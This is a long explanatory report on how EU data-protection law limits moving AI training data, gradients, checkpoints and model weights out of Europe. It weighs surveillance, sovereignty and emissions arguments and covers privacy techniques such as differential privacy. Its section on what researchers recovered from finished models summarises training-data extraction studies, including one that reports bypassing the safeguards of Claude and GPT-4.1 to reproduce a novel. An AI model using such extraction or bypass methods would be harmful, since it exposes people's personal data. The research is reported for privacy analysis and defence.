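| Large foreign | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,200 |

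On these figures the foreign provider is about nine times safer. Real figures would be hard to obtain, but CIPL argues that large cloud companies, with thousands of security engineers, protect data better than most organisations can. A privacy campaigner could reply that the two kinds of exposure are not equivalent. A company normally has to tell the victims of a serious break-in, who can claim compensation, but people whose data a government secretly demands may never know they have anything to complain about.

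CIPL also argues that regulators are fragmenting cloud services. It describes an investigation by 22 European authorities into how public bodies use the cloud. The EDPB concluded that it could be "impossible or extremely challenging" to find effective extra safeguards for some cloud software, and suggested that customers might need another provider. Authorities in France, Denmark, the Netherlands and two German states banned cloud services in schools or expressed concern about them. Yet in 2022 the Dutch government decided that the benefits of the cloud outweighed the risks.

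In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke the data protection rules for those institutions. The Commission and Microsoft both appealed. The regulator closed the case in July 2025, after the Commission limited data transfers and tightened its contract with Microsoft. This suggests that strict enforcement can sometimes change a service without forcing the customer to leave it.

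Cloud companies have responded with separate European services. Microsoft began offering its EU Data Boundary in January 2023, and Amazon announced a European Sovereign Cloud that October. CIPL accepts that such services are useful where the risk is higher. But it warns that too much separation would weaken security teams that rely on information from around the world, and could restrict the data and tools available for training AI.

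Much of CIPL's evidence of harm concerns rules stricter than the GDPR. It cites an estimate by the Leviathan Security Group that localisation raises the cost of hosting data by 30% to 60%, but an organisation under the GDPR can choose among thirty countries without making a transfer. It also cites Ukraine, which required some data to stay in the country until parliament changed the law shortly before the Russian invasion of February 2022, and the government moved essential records to the cloud. The danger was keeping all the data in one country, whereas the GDPR allows copies across the EEA. CIPL also quotes the president of France's Health Data Hub, who said in 2023 that no "sovereign" provider could yet supply the services the hub needed. That problem comes from requirements for European control and would arise even if no data left France.

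Regulators can also reply that the Court of Justice set the standard. The court requires "essentially equivalent" protection, based on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the EDPB has no power to lower that requirement. CIPL calls the risk-based approach part of the GDPR, and some articles require organisations to match their precautions to the likelihood and severity of harm, but Chapter V has no such general rule. Austria's regulator rejected a risk-based defence of Google Analytics in 2022, after a complaint from noyb.

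The EDPB has nevertheless moved some way towards CIPL's position. In its November 2020 draft, it told exporters not to rely on how likely authorities were to seek their data. In the final version, from 2021, it added the option described earlier of going ahead with a documented justification. The importer's record of past requests can help support that justification if other reliable sources back it up. The remaining disagreement is about how much evidence is enough and whether low risk can make up for the lack of a remedy. Regulators have some freedom to decide how much evidence to require, but accepting low risk in place of a remedy would probably take a new judgment or an amendment to the GDPR, and even an amendment would have to comply with the Charter.

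### The case for European-owned computing

CIPL points out that keeping data in Europe does not always keep it from foreign governments, because they can order companies under their jurisdiction to hand over data stored elsewhere. It treats this as a reason to worry less about where data is stored. Supporters of digital sovereignty conclude from the same fact that Europe needs computing under European control. Many would want this even if foreign surveillance posed no privacy risk, because a foreign provider could raise its prices sharply or cut off service on its government's orders.

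The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act*, published on 3 June 2026, relies on this argument. According to the Commission, three companies from outside the EU control more than 70% of the European cloud market, while EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission says the EU-US Data Privacy Framework does not solve the problem, because sovereignty also means being able to keep operating. It says the same of the special European services that cloud companies have launched, because foreign law can still apply to them.

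The proposal would rate cloud services on four "Union assurance levels", mainly for public buyers:

- Ordinary public services would have to use a provider that meets at least level 1, for which providers assess themselves.
- Public bodies whose work helps to preserve public order, in fields such as defence, policing and critical services, would need level 2, 3 or 4. Independent auditors would check providers at these levels.
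- A provider under foreign control could reach level 3 only if the Commission found that its home country had safeguards against unauthorised access and disruption. The Commission would consider whether that country had an adequacy decision.

National governments would decide which activities need which level and review those decisions at least every two years. A body that had to change provider would have up to 12 months to do so. It could buy an unrated service in exceptional cases, such as when no adequate rated service existed or the cost would be disproportionate. Private companies in critical sectors could make similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later require them to do so.

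These rules could affect a training run quite differently from how the GDPR does. The table uses the Polish hospital from the earlier example, assuming it is publicly run and needs one of the higher levels.

| Site | Transfer under the GDPR? | Possible obstacle under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish-owned, in Sweden | No | Only the ordinary audit |
| American-owned, in Sweden | No, if nobody outside the EEA has access | American control |
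| American-owned, in Virginia | Yes, but the Data Privacy Framework may cover it | American control and location |

The American-owned data centre in Sweden uses the same clean grid as its Swedish-owned neighbour, and the GDPR's transfer rules allow the use of both. A sovereignty requirement could rule out the American-owned one. Since foreign companies hold most of the market, such a requirement could remove more clean capacity than the transfer rules do. The effect may well be limited, because the Commission says most public services would not need the highest levels of sovereignty, but it also expects regulated private industries to imitate public buyers.

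The act was still a proposal in November 2026. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* explains that Parliament and the Council of national governments must both agree to it under the ordinary legislative procedure. On 11 November, members of Parliament presented a report on reducing dependence on foreign providers, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) expects the assurance levels to be among the most disputed issues in the negotiations.

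*Cloud and AI development act* (EPRS, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that several European groups support the proposed act and that most objections come from outside the EU. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026), the technology trade association CCIA calls the proposal discriminatory. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms companies that could gain business from the proposal, welcomes it but asks for proportionate requirements and affordable low-carbon energy.

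Some supporters of sovereignty think the proposal is too weak. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) argues that it will probably preserve the status quo, partly because it treats dependence on foreign providers as an information security problem. The University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026) reports that researchers at Irion's institute also worry that the proposal encourages data centres to expand rapidly with little attention to sustainability. The proposal aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. If much of the new capacity went to countries with clean grids, it would ease the shortage of clean sites described earlier, but the Commission also wants capacity spread evenly across member states, which include Poland.

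### Whether environmental benefits count under the GDPR

Emissions play little part in the arguments over surveillance and sovereignty. In *Sustainable AI Regulation* (2023), Philipp Hacker argues that courts and regulators should take emissions into account when interpreting the GDPR, even though it contains no rule about them.

Under the GDPR, a company can use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, needs the data to pursue that interest, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. AI developers often need this option because they cannot ask millions of people for consent. This test already counts benefits to society in favour of using the data, and Hacker argues that it should also count harms to society. He adds that processing data inherently produces emissions and that climate change will harm most people in the EU.

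On this reading, a company that trains a large neural network would need a stronger justification than one that does ordinary office computing. Emissions alone would rarely make training unlawful, but in an extreme case a model intended purely for entertainment might fail the test.

The same reasoning could limit individual rights. In Hacker's example, a developer has trained a cancer-detection model on medical records that it believed were anonymous. New techniques make a woman in the data identifiable, and she asks the developer to erase her records. If that meant retraining the whole model, and retraining emitted as much as a medium-sized town does in a year, Hacker thinks there is a case for refusing. The decision would also depend on how sensitive the data was and whether the developer could have prepared a way to remove her records with less retraining, such as training on separate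 portions of the dataset so that it had to retrain on only one.

Hacker concedes that someone requesting erasure would have a decent chance of winning on a literal reading of the GDPR. His argument for refusing the request depends on courts accepting an exception that is not in the text. The EU Charter mentions environmental protection only as a principle, which gives individuals no right to sue, so Hacker relies on the rights to life, health and property that climate change threatens. Litigants have used such rights successfully in Dutch and German climate cases, but using them to refuse someone's request for erasure is a much bolder step.

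The argument would be even harder to extend to transfers. Balancing interests helps to decide whether a company may use data, whereas Chapter V adds conditions that apply even when the use is lawful. One of these conditions is a minimum level of protection, which lower emissions do not provide. Chapter V also already contains an exception for the public interest, so there is no obvious gap for a court to fill.

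Hacker's reasoning better supports moves within Europe. If a Polish company trains on coal power when it could lawfully use a Swedish site, the avoidable emissions would count against the company. Hacker also suggests requiring developers to train at facilities that get a minimum share of their energy from renewables, perhaps 50%. He notes that sunny places can be hot, so data centres there may need more water for cooling. If regulators judged facilities by the national grid, a French site would also fail to meet that minimum because most French electricity is nuclear, while a German site would pass despite having nearly seven times the carbon intensity.

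### Moving to a cleaner country under the public-interest exception

Article 49 allows a transfer that is "necessary for important reasons of public interest". A Frankfurt company might try to use this exception to train on its customers' records in a country that has no adequacy decision and whose surveillance law fails the company's assessment. If that country's hydropower emits an average of 20 grams of greenhouse gases per kilowatt-hour, a 10 GWh training run would emit 200 tonnes there, compared with 3,810 tonnes in Germany.

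EU law, or the law of the company's own member state, must recognise the interest. Climate protection should pass that test. The EU treaties list it as an aim of environmental policy, and the European Climate Law commits the EU to climate neutrality by 2050. The EDPB says in its 2018 guidelines on Article 49 that an international agreement the EU has joined can help show that an interest is recognised, and the EU has joined the Paris Agreement on climate change. Under the guidelines, private companies can also use the exception, because it depends on the interest rather than the type of organisation.

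It is much less clear that the transfer serves that interest in the way the exception requires. The GDPR's preamble lists purposes that qualify, such as customs cooperation, tracing infectious diseases and fighting doping in sport. Officials tracing an infection need the patient's details, so the transfer directly serves the public purpose. The Frankfurt company's climate benefit comes from the electricity, not from its customers' records. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the company is sending the records for a commercial purpose.

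The transfer must also be necessary, so the company has to compare the foreign site with the best site it could use without the exception. These figures use the average intensities given earlier.

| Cleanest available site without the exception | Emissions there | Extra saving from the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 300 t | 100 t |
| Sweden | 410 t | 210 t |
| France | 560 t | 360 t |
| Germany, because cleaner sites are full | 3,810 t | 3,610 t |

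If the company can find space in Norway, Sweden or France, the transfer saves little and is not necessary. The case for the transfer is stronger if every cleaner site is full, but a regulator could still ask why the company cannot wait for space, anonymise the records or train a smaller model. The emissions cap also weakens the case, because under a completely fixed cap the transfer would add 200 tonnes to total emissions.

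The company would have more trouble if it trained regularly. The GDPR does not expressly limit this Article 49 exception to occasional transfers, as it does some others, but the EDPB says that organisations must not use it for large-scale, systematic transfers.

A member state could pass a law declaring low-carbon computing an important public interest, but this would not make the transfer necessary. Adequacy decisions are a more promising route. In 2017 the Commission said it considers trade ties and the volume of data flows, among other things, when it chooses which countries to assess. It could add clean electricity to those criteria without lowering the standard a country has to meet.

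### Facts that could narrow the dispute

Measurement cannot settle whether low risk makes up for the lack of a legal remedy, or how much Europe should give up for independence from American companies. But both sides also make factual assumptions.

One question is whether a trained model contains personal data. If it doesn't, a company can train in Europe and send the model anywhere, so strict limits on moving the records burden it less. If a model can reveal someone's records, the worry about copies that nobody can get back also applies to checkpoints and perhaps to gradients. The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, could also affect the answer.

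They also disagree about how long the legal routes will last. CIPL wrote in 2024 that the EU-US framework and international agreements on government access should be robust enough to support transfers. noyb argues that the framework repeats its predecessor's faults, and if so, the framework may not survive. That risk matters less to a company planning a ten-week training run than to one choosing where to build a data centre that will operate for twenty years.

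CIPL's claim that strict conditions amount to localisation should be testable. If it is right, companies should build or rent more computing in countries that adopt rules like the GDPR's than they otherwise would. The new European services from Microsoft and Amazon fit that prediction, but they could equally be a response to politics, customers' preferences or the need for faster connections.

How much the limits increase emissions is also a factual question, but nobody can settle it without figures for spare capacity and marginal emissions at both the sites the limits allow and those they exclude.

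## Whether moving a trained model moves personal data

Chapter V of the GDPR covers a trained model only if the model contains personal data. If it doesn't, a company could train a model on patients' records in Warsaw and send it to any country, and hospitals in Warsaw and Virginia could freely exchange model updates. Keeping the records in Warsaw achieves much less if the model does contain personal data, because Chapter V then also covers sending the model abroad.

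Whether a trained model carries personal data matters less when a developer moves a whole training run to a cleaner grid, because the records have to move too. A developer can avoid the question by training a general model on a clean grid abroad, then bringing it to Europe and adapting it there to patients' records. Bringing a model into Europe is not a transfer out, and adapting a model usually takes far less electricity than training one from scratch. The question comes up again if the adapted model has to leave Europe, because it has learned from the records.

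### When data is anonymous

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) treat data as anonymous if either it does not relate to a person or that person is neither identified nor identifiable. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. For example, if only one person on a street is both wearing a black suit and walking a dog, that description identifies them.

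The risk of identification must be insignificant, though it need not be zero, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. A method does not count if it is practically impossible, takes disproportionate time, money and labour, or is illegal, but the EDPB does count illegal methods if there is evidence that the law would not stop people from using them. It also says that a contract forbidding identification is not equivalent to a legal prohibition, and warns against assuming that nobody would have a motive to identify people.

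The EDPB lists foreign intelligence agencies among those who might identify people. An exporter that calls its data anonymous to avoid assessing a country's surveillance law may therefore still have to consider that country's intelligence agencies.

Pseudonymised data is personal data for whoever holds the key. Regulators and courts have disagreed about whether it is also personal data for a recipient who cannot get the key.

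### The same data in different hands

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) answered that question in EDPS v SRB, a case that began with the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, and kept the information linking the codes to people. Several of those people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed that Deloitte had received personal data.

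On 4 September 2025 the CJEU rejected the EDPS's argument that pseudonymised data is personal for everyone simply because a key exists. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be for Deloitte, provided it could not undo the coding or identify the commenters by other means, such as comparing the comments with other information.

The SRB still lost on the duty to inform, because people need to know who may receive their data when an organisation collects it, and at that point the comments were personal data for the SRB. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), explains that whose perspective counts when deciding whether data is personal depends on the circumstances of the processing.

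The EDPB had warned the court that this approach could let organisations send pseudonymised data to third countries without restriction. The court replied that the data counts as personal again if the recipient passes it to someone who may have reasonable means of identifying people. It did not decide whether Chapter V applies if a recipient in a third country cannot identify anyone.

*What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers*, a commentary by the law firm Kennedys, suggests that such a transfer may fall outside Chapter V. The opposite reading seems at least as plausible, because the exporter has the key, which makes the data personal for the exporter at the time of transfer. The EDPB's draft also says that a controller in this position must keep meeting all its GDPR obligations for the data. Until a court settles the point, an exporter that skips Chapter V is taking a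 risk.

The ruling probably changes nothing for most training in the cloud. Under the draft guidelines, a company that processes data on a controller's behalf must judge whether the data is personal from the controller's perspective. If a Polish hospital hires a Virginia cloud company to train a model on coded patient records and holds the key to the code, the records are personal data for the cloud company too, even if nobody there could identify a patient. The EDPB lists the transfer rules in Articles 44 and 46 among the obligations that follow. The records might not be personal data for a research institute that decides for itself how to use them and cannot identify the patients.

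Some data is hard to anonymise for any recipient. Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, points out that even if a genetic dataset is kept from patients' relatives, someone else could use the relatives' genetic information to identify a patient. The draft guidelines were open for comment until 30 October 2026, so the final version may differ.

### The EDPB's test for a trained model

The GDPR's transfer rules are difficult to apply to a trained model because its parameters do not look like records about people. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered that such a model is not always anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. Regulators therefore have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

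Some models cannot be anonymous because their purpose is to provide personal data. One example is a model that imitates a particular person's voice. For any other model, two risks must be insignificant for every person in the training data:

- that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain it from the model's answers, deliberately or by accident.

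This is a strict test, since a model that has memorised the records of one patient in a million could fail it. Regulators must also consider people who might get hold of the model without permission, and what someone could learn from direct access to it. Users of a chatbot see only the answers that its filters let through, but a company that receives the weights when a model moves can examine the parameters, remove the filters and ask as many questions as it likes. Tests of the chatbot therefore cannot show that the weights are anonymous.

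If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's later use. If the model still contains personal data, another company that wants to use it should first check whether the developer trained it lawfully.

The 2026 draft also distinguishes learning about people in general from revealing something about one person. For example, a bank's old loan records might show that customers with certain characteristics often fail to repay. The bank can then predict that a new applicant with those characteristics is a poor risk, but this does not make the old records data about the applicant.

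The EDPB suggests testing whether an inference about a person depends on their records by comparing two versions of the supposedly anonymous data, one produced with those records and one without. The inference depends on the records if it works only with the first version. Running this test for every patient would mean retraining a model thousands of times. Differential privacy, described below, puts a mathematical limit on the difference between the two versions.

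### Hamburg's view that language models store no personal data

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), published five months before the EDPB's opinion, argues that merely storing a language model does not count as processing personal data. If so, sending a model abroad would not count as a transfer of personal data. The paper accepts that training on personal data must comply with the GDPR, and that the regulation can apply to users' prompts and the system's answers.

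Hamburg's main argument is about tokens, the pieces into which a language model divides text. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", all of which also occur in other words. Training adjusts numbers that represent how tokens relate to one another. Hamburg contrasts tokens and these numbers with the identifiers in earlier CJEU cases, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which point to a particular person or thing. It concludes that a model's contents do not relate to anyone, so there is no need to ask how easily someone could identify a person from them. It also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key can restore the full training text.

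The argument about tokens would also apply to a text file, which stores a name as a series of numbers that mean nothing individually. The name is still personal data because software can reconstruct it from those numbers. The EDPB points out that information can relate to someone even when it is encoded in a way that hides the connection. If someone can recover one patient's entry, it doesn't matter that nobody can restore the whole training set.

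Hamburg's other argument is stronger. Hamburg accepts that researchers have made models reproduce personal information, particularly models adapted to a specific task. But it argues that such attacks take expertise and money, may be illegal in Germany, and usually require access to the training data to check which outputs are real. An example in the EDPB's 2026 draft partly supports this argument. In the example, someone tries to infer the salaries of everyone in a large organisation and succeeds for one employee, but cannot tell which one. The EDPB does not count this as effective identification.

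How much this helps an exporter depends on who receives the model. A hospital can easily check a model's output against its own patient records. If the EDPB's rule about processors applies to models in the same way, a foreign cloud company that stores the hospital's model would have to judge whether it is personal data by what the hospital could find out. So the same model might be anonymous for an independent buyer but personal data for the cloud company.

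Hamburg's regulator cites its Danish counterpart, which compares a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregate results. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports that Baden-Wuerttemberg's regulator takes a different view from Hamburg's. It says that people may be identifiable from numerically coded data and that providers must check whether their systems reveal personal data to others.

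VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* takes a middle position. The law firm treats the prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model contains personal data depends on which prompts are reasonably likely in each application. This approach works well for a hospital's internal tool, but it is less reassuring for a model that leaves the hospital, because the hospital no longer controls the prompts.

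### What researchers have recovered from finished models

Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, especially ones that appear many times. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), one of the studies the EDPB cites, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and selected 1,800 samples that showed signs of memorisation. They found that 604 contained memorised training text. Of these, 46 named people in text that wasn't from news reports, and 32 contained contact details.

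The researchers chose the samples without consulting the training data, and a third of their guesses were right. Their best method was right about two-thirds of the time. An attacker can therefore sometimes tell memorized text from invented text with fair confidence, which weakens Hamburg's argument about checking.

The argument that extraction is too expensive is also weaker. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that about $200 of queries to ChatGPT recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text, some of which included personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses.

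Newer commercial models can still reproduce long texts. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover books from four models released in the first half of 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of the other two.

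These results provide little evidence of how often models memorise ordinary people's records. A famous novel and quotations from it appear on many websites, while a patient's record may appear in the training data only once. Developers can also remove duplicates before training, which reduces memorisation.

A model's limited size also offers some protection. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that models like GPT can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. By that figure, a 12-billion-parameter model could memorise at most about 5.4 gigabytes of the terabyte of text that might go into training it. But 5.4 gigabytes is enough for 2.7 million records of 2 kilobytes each, so this limit does not show that any particular patient's data is safe.

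In a different kind of attack, called membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether someone's data was in the training set. That alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of HIV patients, learning that a man's record was among them would reveal his diagnosis. The attacker usually looks for signs that the model predicts the man's record better than it would if it hadn't been trained on that record.

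Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker can tell which texts a language model was trained on in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained many comparison models, with and without particular texts, and used them to attack language models with up to 1 billion parameters. In realistic conditions, the attack ranked a randomly chosen text from the training data above one from outside it less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

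Even a better attack can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an attack flags 5% of the people in the training data and 1% of everyone else, and that 100 of 100,000 people are in the data. It would flag 5 people correctly and 999 wrongly. Each flagged person has about a 0.5% chance of being in the data, which would not usually justify treating them differently. The risk is greater if the attacker already has a short list of likely patients, or if the developer trained the model repeatedly on a small dataset, as a hospital might.

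### What gradients can reveal

Gradients can reveal more than finished weights, because a gradient may come from only a few examples. The simplest case is a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant. For one patient, the gradient for each weight is

gradient for a weight = error × that input,

and the gradient for the constant is just the error. Dividing one by the other gives the input exactly.

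Suppose a patient is 52 years old with a blood pressure of 140, and the model's error is 0.5. The gradients for the age and blood pressure weights are 26 and 70, and the gradient for the constant is 0.5. Dividing 26 and 70 by 0.5 gives 52 and 140, the patient's age and blood pressure. Now suppose the site averages this patient's gradients with those of a 30-year-old with a blood pressure of 120 and an error of −0.3. The averages are 8.5, 17 and 0.1, and the same division gives 85 and 170, which match neither patient.

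Averaging gradients over several examples makes each one harder to recover, but larger models have many more parameters, which can give an attacker enough information to separate the examples. In *DAGER*, Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) almost perfectly reconstructed batches of up to 128 pieces of text from the gradients of language models. They assumed that the attacker knows the model and sees the gradients from a single training step.

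Real systems often give an attacker less information. In *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (2025), Du, Hu and colleagues reviewed such attacks and found that they have clear limits in realistic conditions and often fail against simple defences. In DiLoCo, the distributed training method described earlier, each site sends the combined result of hundreds of steps. That probably makes reconstruction much harder than in the DAGER tests, but the exporter would still have to show that the risk is insignificant.

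Checkpoints can expose updates too. Anyone who receives two consecutive checkpoints can subtract one from the other to see what the model learned in between. Many checkpoints also contain running averages of recent gradients, which the training algorithm needs to resume. A single set of final weights reveals less about the most recent batches.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets a central server add up the sites' updates without seeing any of them individually. Each pair of sites shares a secret random number. One site adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the random numbers cancel out in the total.

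Suppose sites in Warsaw, Stockholm and London want to lower a parameter by 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02, respectively. Warsaw and Stockholm agree on the number 5, Warsaw and London on 2, and Stockholm and London on 7.

| Site | True update | Random numbers | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 0.10 | +5 +2 | 7.10 |
| Stockholm | 0.06 | −5 +7 | 2.06 |
| London | 0.02 | −2 −7 | −8.98 |
| Total | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |

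The server can compute the total, 0.18, and the average, 0.06, but not what each site contributed. Real systems use a form of arithmetic that makes each masked number look completely random.

Secure aggregation hides little if there are only two sites. If hospitals in Warsaw and Virginia train a model together and both receive the total, the Virginia hospital can subtract its own update to get Warsaw's. With more sites, several can cooperate to isolate another's update in the same way. It also does not prevent the finished model from memorising training data, because it is designed to deliver the correct total.

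The EDPS is similarly cautious in its 2025 TechDispatch paper on federated learning. It accepts that leaving raw data at its source can help limit how much data organisations share, but warns that model updates can leak information about people. It recommends combining federated learning with other protections, such as secure aggregation and differential privacy.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the result of training. The training method must include some randomness, so that it could produce a range of different models. Take any two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a particular person's data. The method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

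P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

Epsilon (ε) measures the possible loss of privacy, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a very small allowance for cases where the main limit fails. The inequality must hold in both directions, so that adding or removing the person's data makes little difference.

The table shows what this means for someone who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient was in the data. It ignores δ.

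| ε | Largest change in probability | Highest possible suspicion after seeing the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks usually reveal much less. But a guarantee with an ε of 8 does little by itself to show that the risk is insignificant. The GDPR sets no value of ε at which a model becomes anonymous.

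Developers usually achieve differential privacy by shrinking any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed size, to limit each example's influence, and then adding random noise to the sum of the gradients. Both steps make learning less accurate.

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with an ε of at most 2. Google tested it and detected no memorisation of the training text. But the model scored only 26.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Gemma 3, Google's ordinary model of similar size, scored 38.3% on ARC-Challenge and 39.8% on TriviaQA. Google said VaultGemma performed similarly to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Private training also tends to need more computation to reach a given quality, which could offset some of the emissions saved by moving to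 a cleaner grid.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person. If a patient's history fills ten sequences, the limit for the whole history could be as high as an ε of 20. A hospital that wants to protect patients has to limit the influence of each patient's complete record on the model, which usually reduces accuracy more than limiting the influence of each sequence.

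Adapting an existing model can reduce accuracy much less. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021), Yu, Naik and colleagues adapted the RoBERTa-Large model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was 87.8% with an ε of 6.7, compared with 90.2% without differential privacy. The privacy guarantee covers only the data used for the adaptation, but if a hospital adapts a general model, that data includes its patients' records. The hospital would probably want an ε smaller than 6.7, which would reduce accuracy further.

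### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission tried to settle part of the legal dispute in November 2025 by proposing the Digital Omnibus. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission wanted to amend the GDPR's definition of personal data so that data would not necessarily be personal even if it could be used to identify someone. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which supports the change, says it would write the holder-by-holder approach into law.

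The Commission also wanted the power to issue further rules on pseudonymised data. The EDPB and the EDPS objected to both ideas in a joint opinion. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they said a definition should explain what personal data is, not what it isn't, and that the Commission should not decide when pseudonymised data stops being personal.

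The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, announced its position on 21 October 2026 in *Council agrees position to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules* (2026). It kept the existing definition of personal data and added an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation. An earlier Council working paper proposed asking the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people.

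In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the campaign group network EDRi had already welcomed the removal of the new definition from an earlier Council draft. Truth on the Market complains that the Council's compromise gives businesses less reform and the EDPB more power. The practical difference may be smaller than either side suggests. If the definition stays the same, so does the CJEU's interpretation of it, and coded data can still be personal for one holder and not for another.

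The Council also wants to let AI companies rely on legitimate interest to train on personal data. They already can if they pass the balancing test described earlier. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) apply that test to training data collected from websites.

noyb's *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) argues that the Council's Article 88bis would presume that companies pass this test whenever they use data "in the context of AI". Max Schrems says companies' profits would then typically take priority over people's privacy. The Council added references to the right to object and to existing duties to protect data, but noyb says that these would apply anyway. White's account is milder and describes the changes as clarifications that keep appropriate safeguards. If noyb reads the text correctly,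 the most important change is that companies would no longer have to show that their interest outweighs people's rights in each case.

noyb also fears that the change would send more European data to American and Chinese companies. It could increase demand for such transfers, but a lawful ground for training is not permission to transfer. A Frankfurt company with a legitimate interest in training on its customers' messages could use a site in Sweden. To send the messages to another company in Virginia, it would still need a route under Chapter V. The EDPB's three criteria for a transfer do not depend on why the exporter may use the data.

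None of this is law yet. White reported on 22 October that negotiations between the Council, Parliament and the Commission could begin only after Parliament agreed its own position. So the existing definition, the 2025 ruling and the EDPB's opinion are still the basis for deciding what may leave Europe.

### Likely status of what a training run moves

The table applies these rules to an exporter in the EEA that trains on personal data. All the answers except the one in the first row depend on the facts of each case.

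| Material | Likely status | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Personal data | Anonymisation that leaves only an insignificant risk of identifying anyone |
| Pseudonymised data | Personal data for the holder of the key and its processors, but perhaps not for an independent recipient | The recipient obtains the key or matching information, or a court decides how Chapter V applies |
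| Gradients | Probably personal data if they come from small batches, less certain if they combine many people's records | Secure aggregation across many sites, or differential privacy with a small ε for each person |
| Checkpoints | Uncertain, with a higher risk if the recipient gets several in a row or recent gradient averages | Removing the gradient averages, sending fewer checkpoints, or training with differential privacy |
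| Final weights | Uncertain, but personal data if someone could reasonably extract information about even one person in the training data | Evidence that the model resists extraction and membership inference, or a new attack that succeeds |

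## How dependable the legal routes out of Europe are

A company that trains a model in Virginia on European records needs a legal route for the data that lasts at least as long as the training run, or for decades if it builds a data centre there for such work. The EU's Court of Justice has invalidated two adequacy decisions for the United States, and a challenge to the third is pending.

Adequacy decisions for other countries have proved far more stable than those for the United States. On 26 July 2000 the European Commission adopted one for Switzerland and one for Safe Harbor, the first American scheme. Only the Swiss decision is still in force. *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission reviewed eleven older decisions in January 2024 and kept them all. A company that moves its training to Switzerland therefore takes much less legal risk than one that moves it to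 the United States.

### Why the court annulled Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield

American companies that joined Safe Harbor promised to follow a set of privacy principles. In 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence agencies collected data, Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to servers in the United States. The regulator rejected the complaint, partly because the Commission had already found that Safe Harbor protected data adequately.

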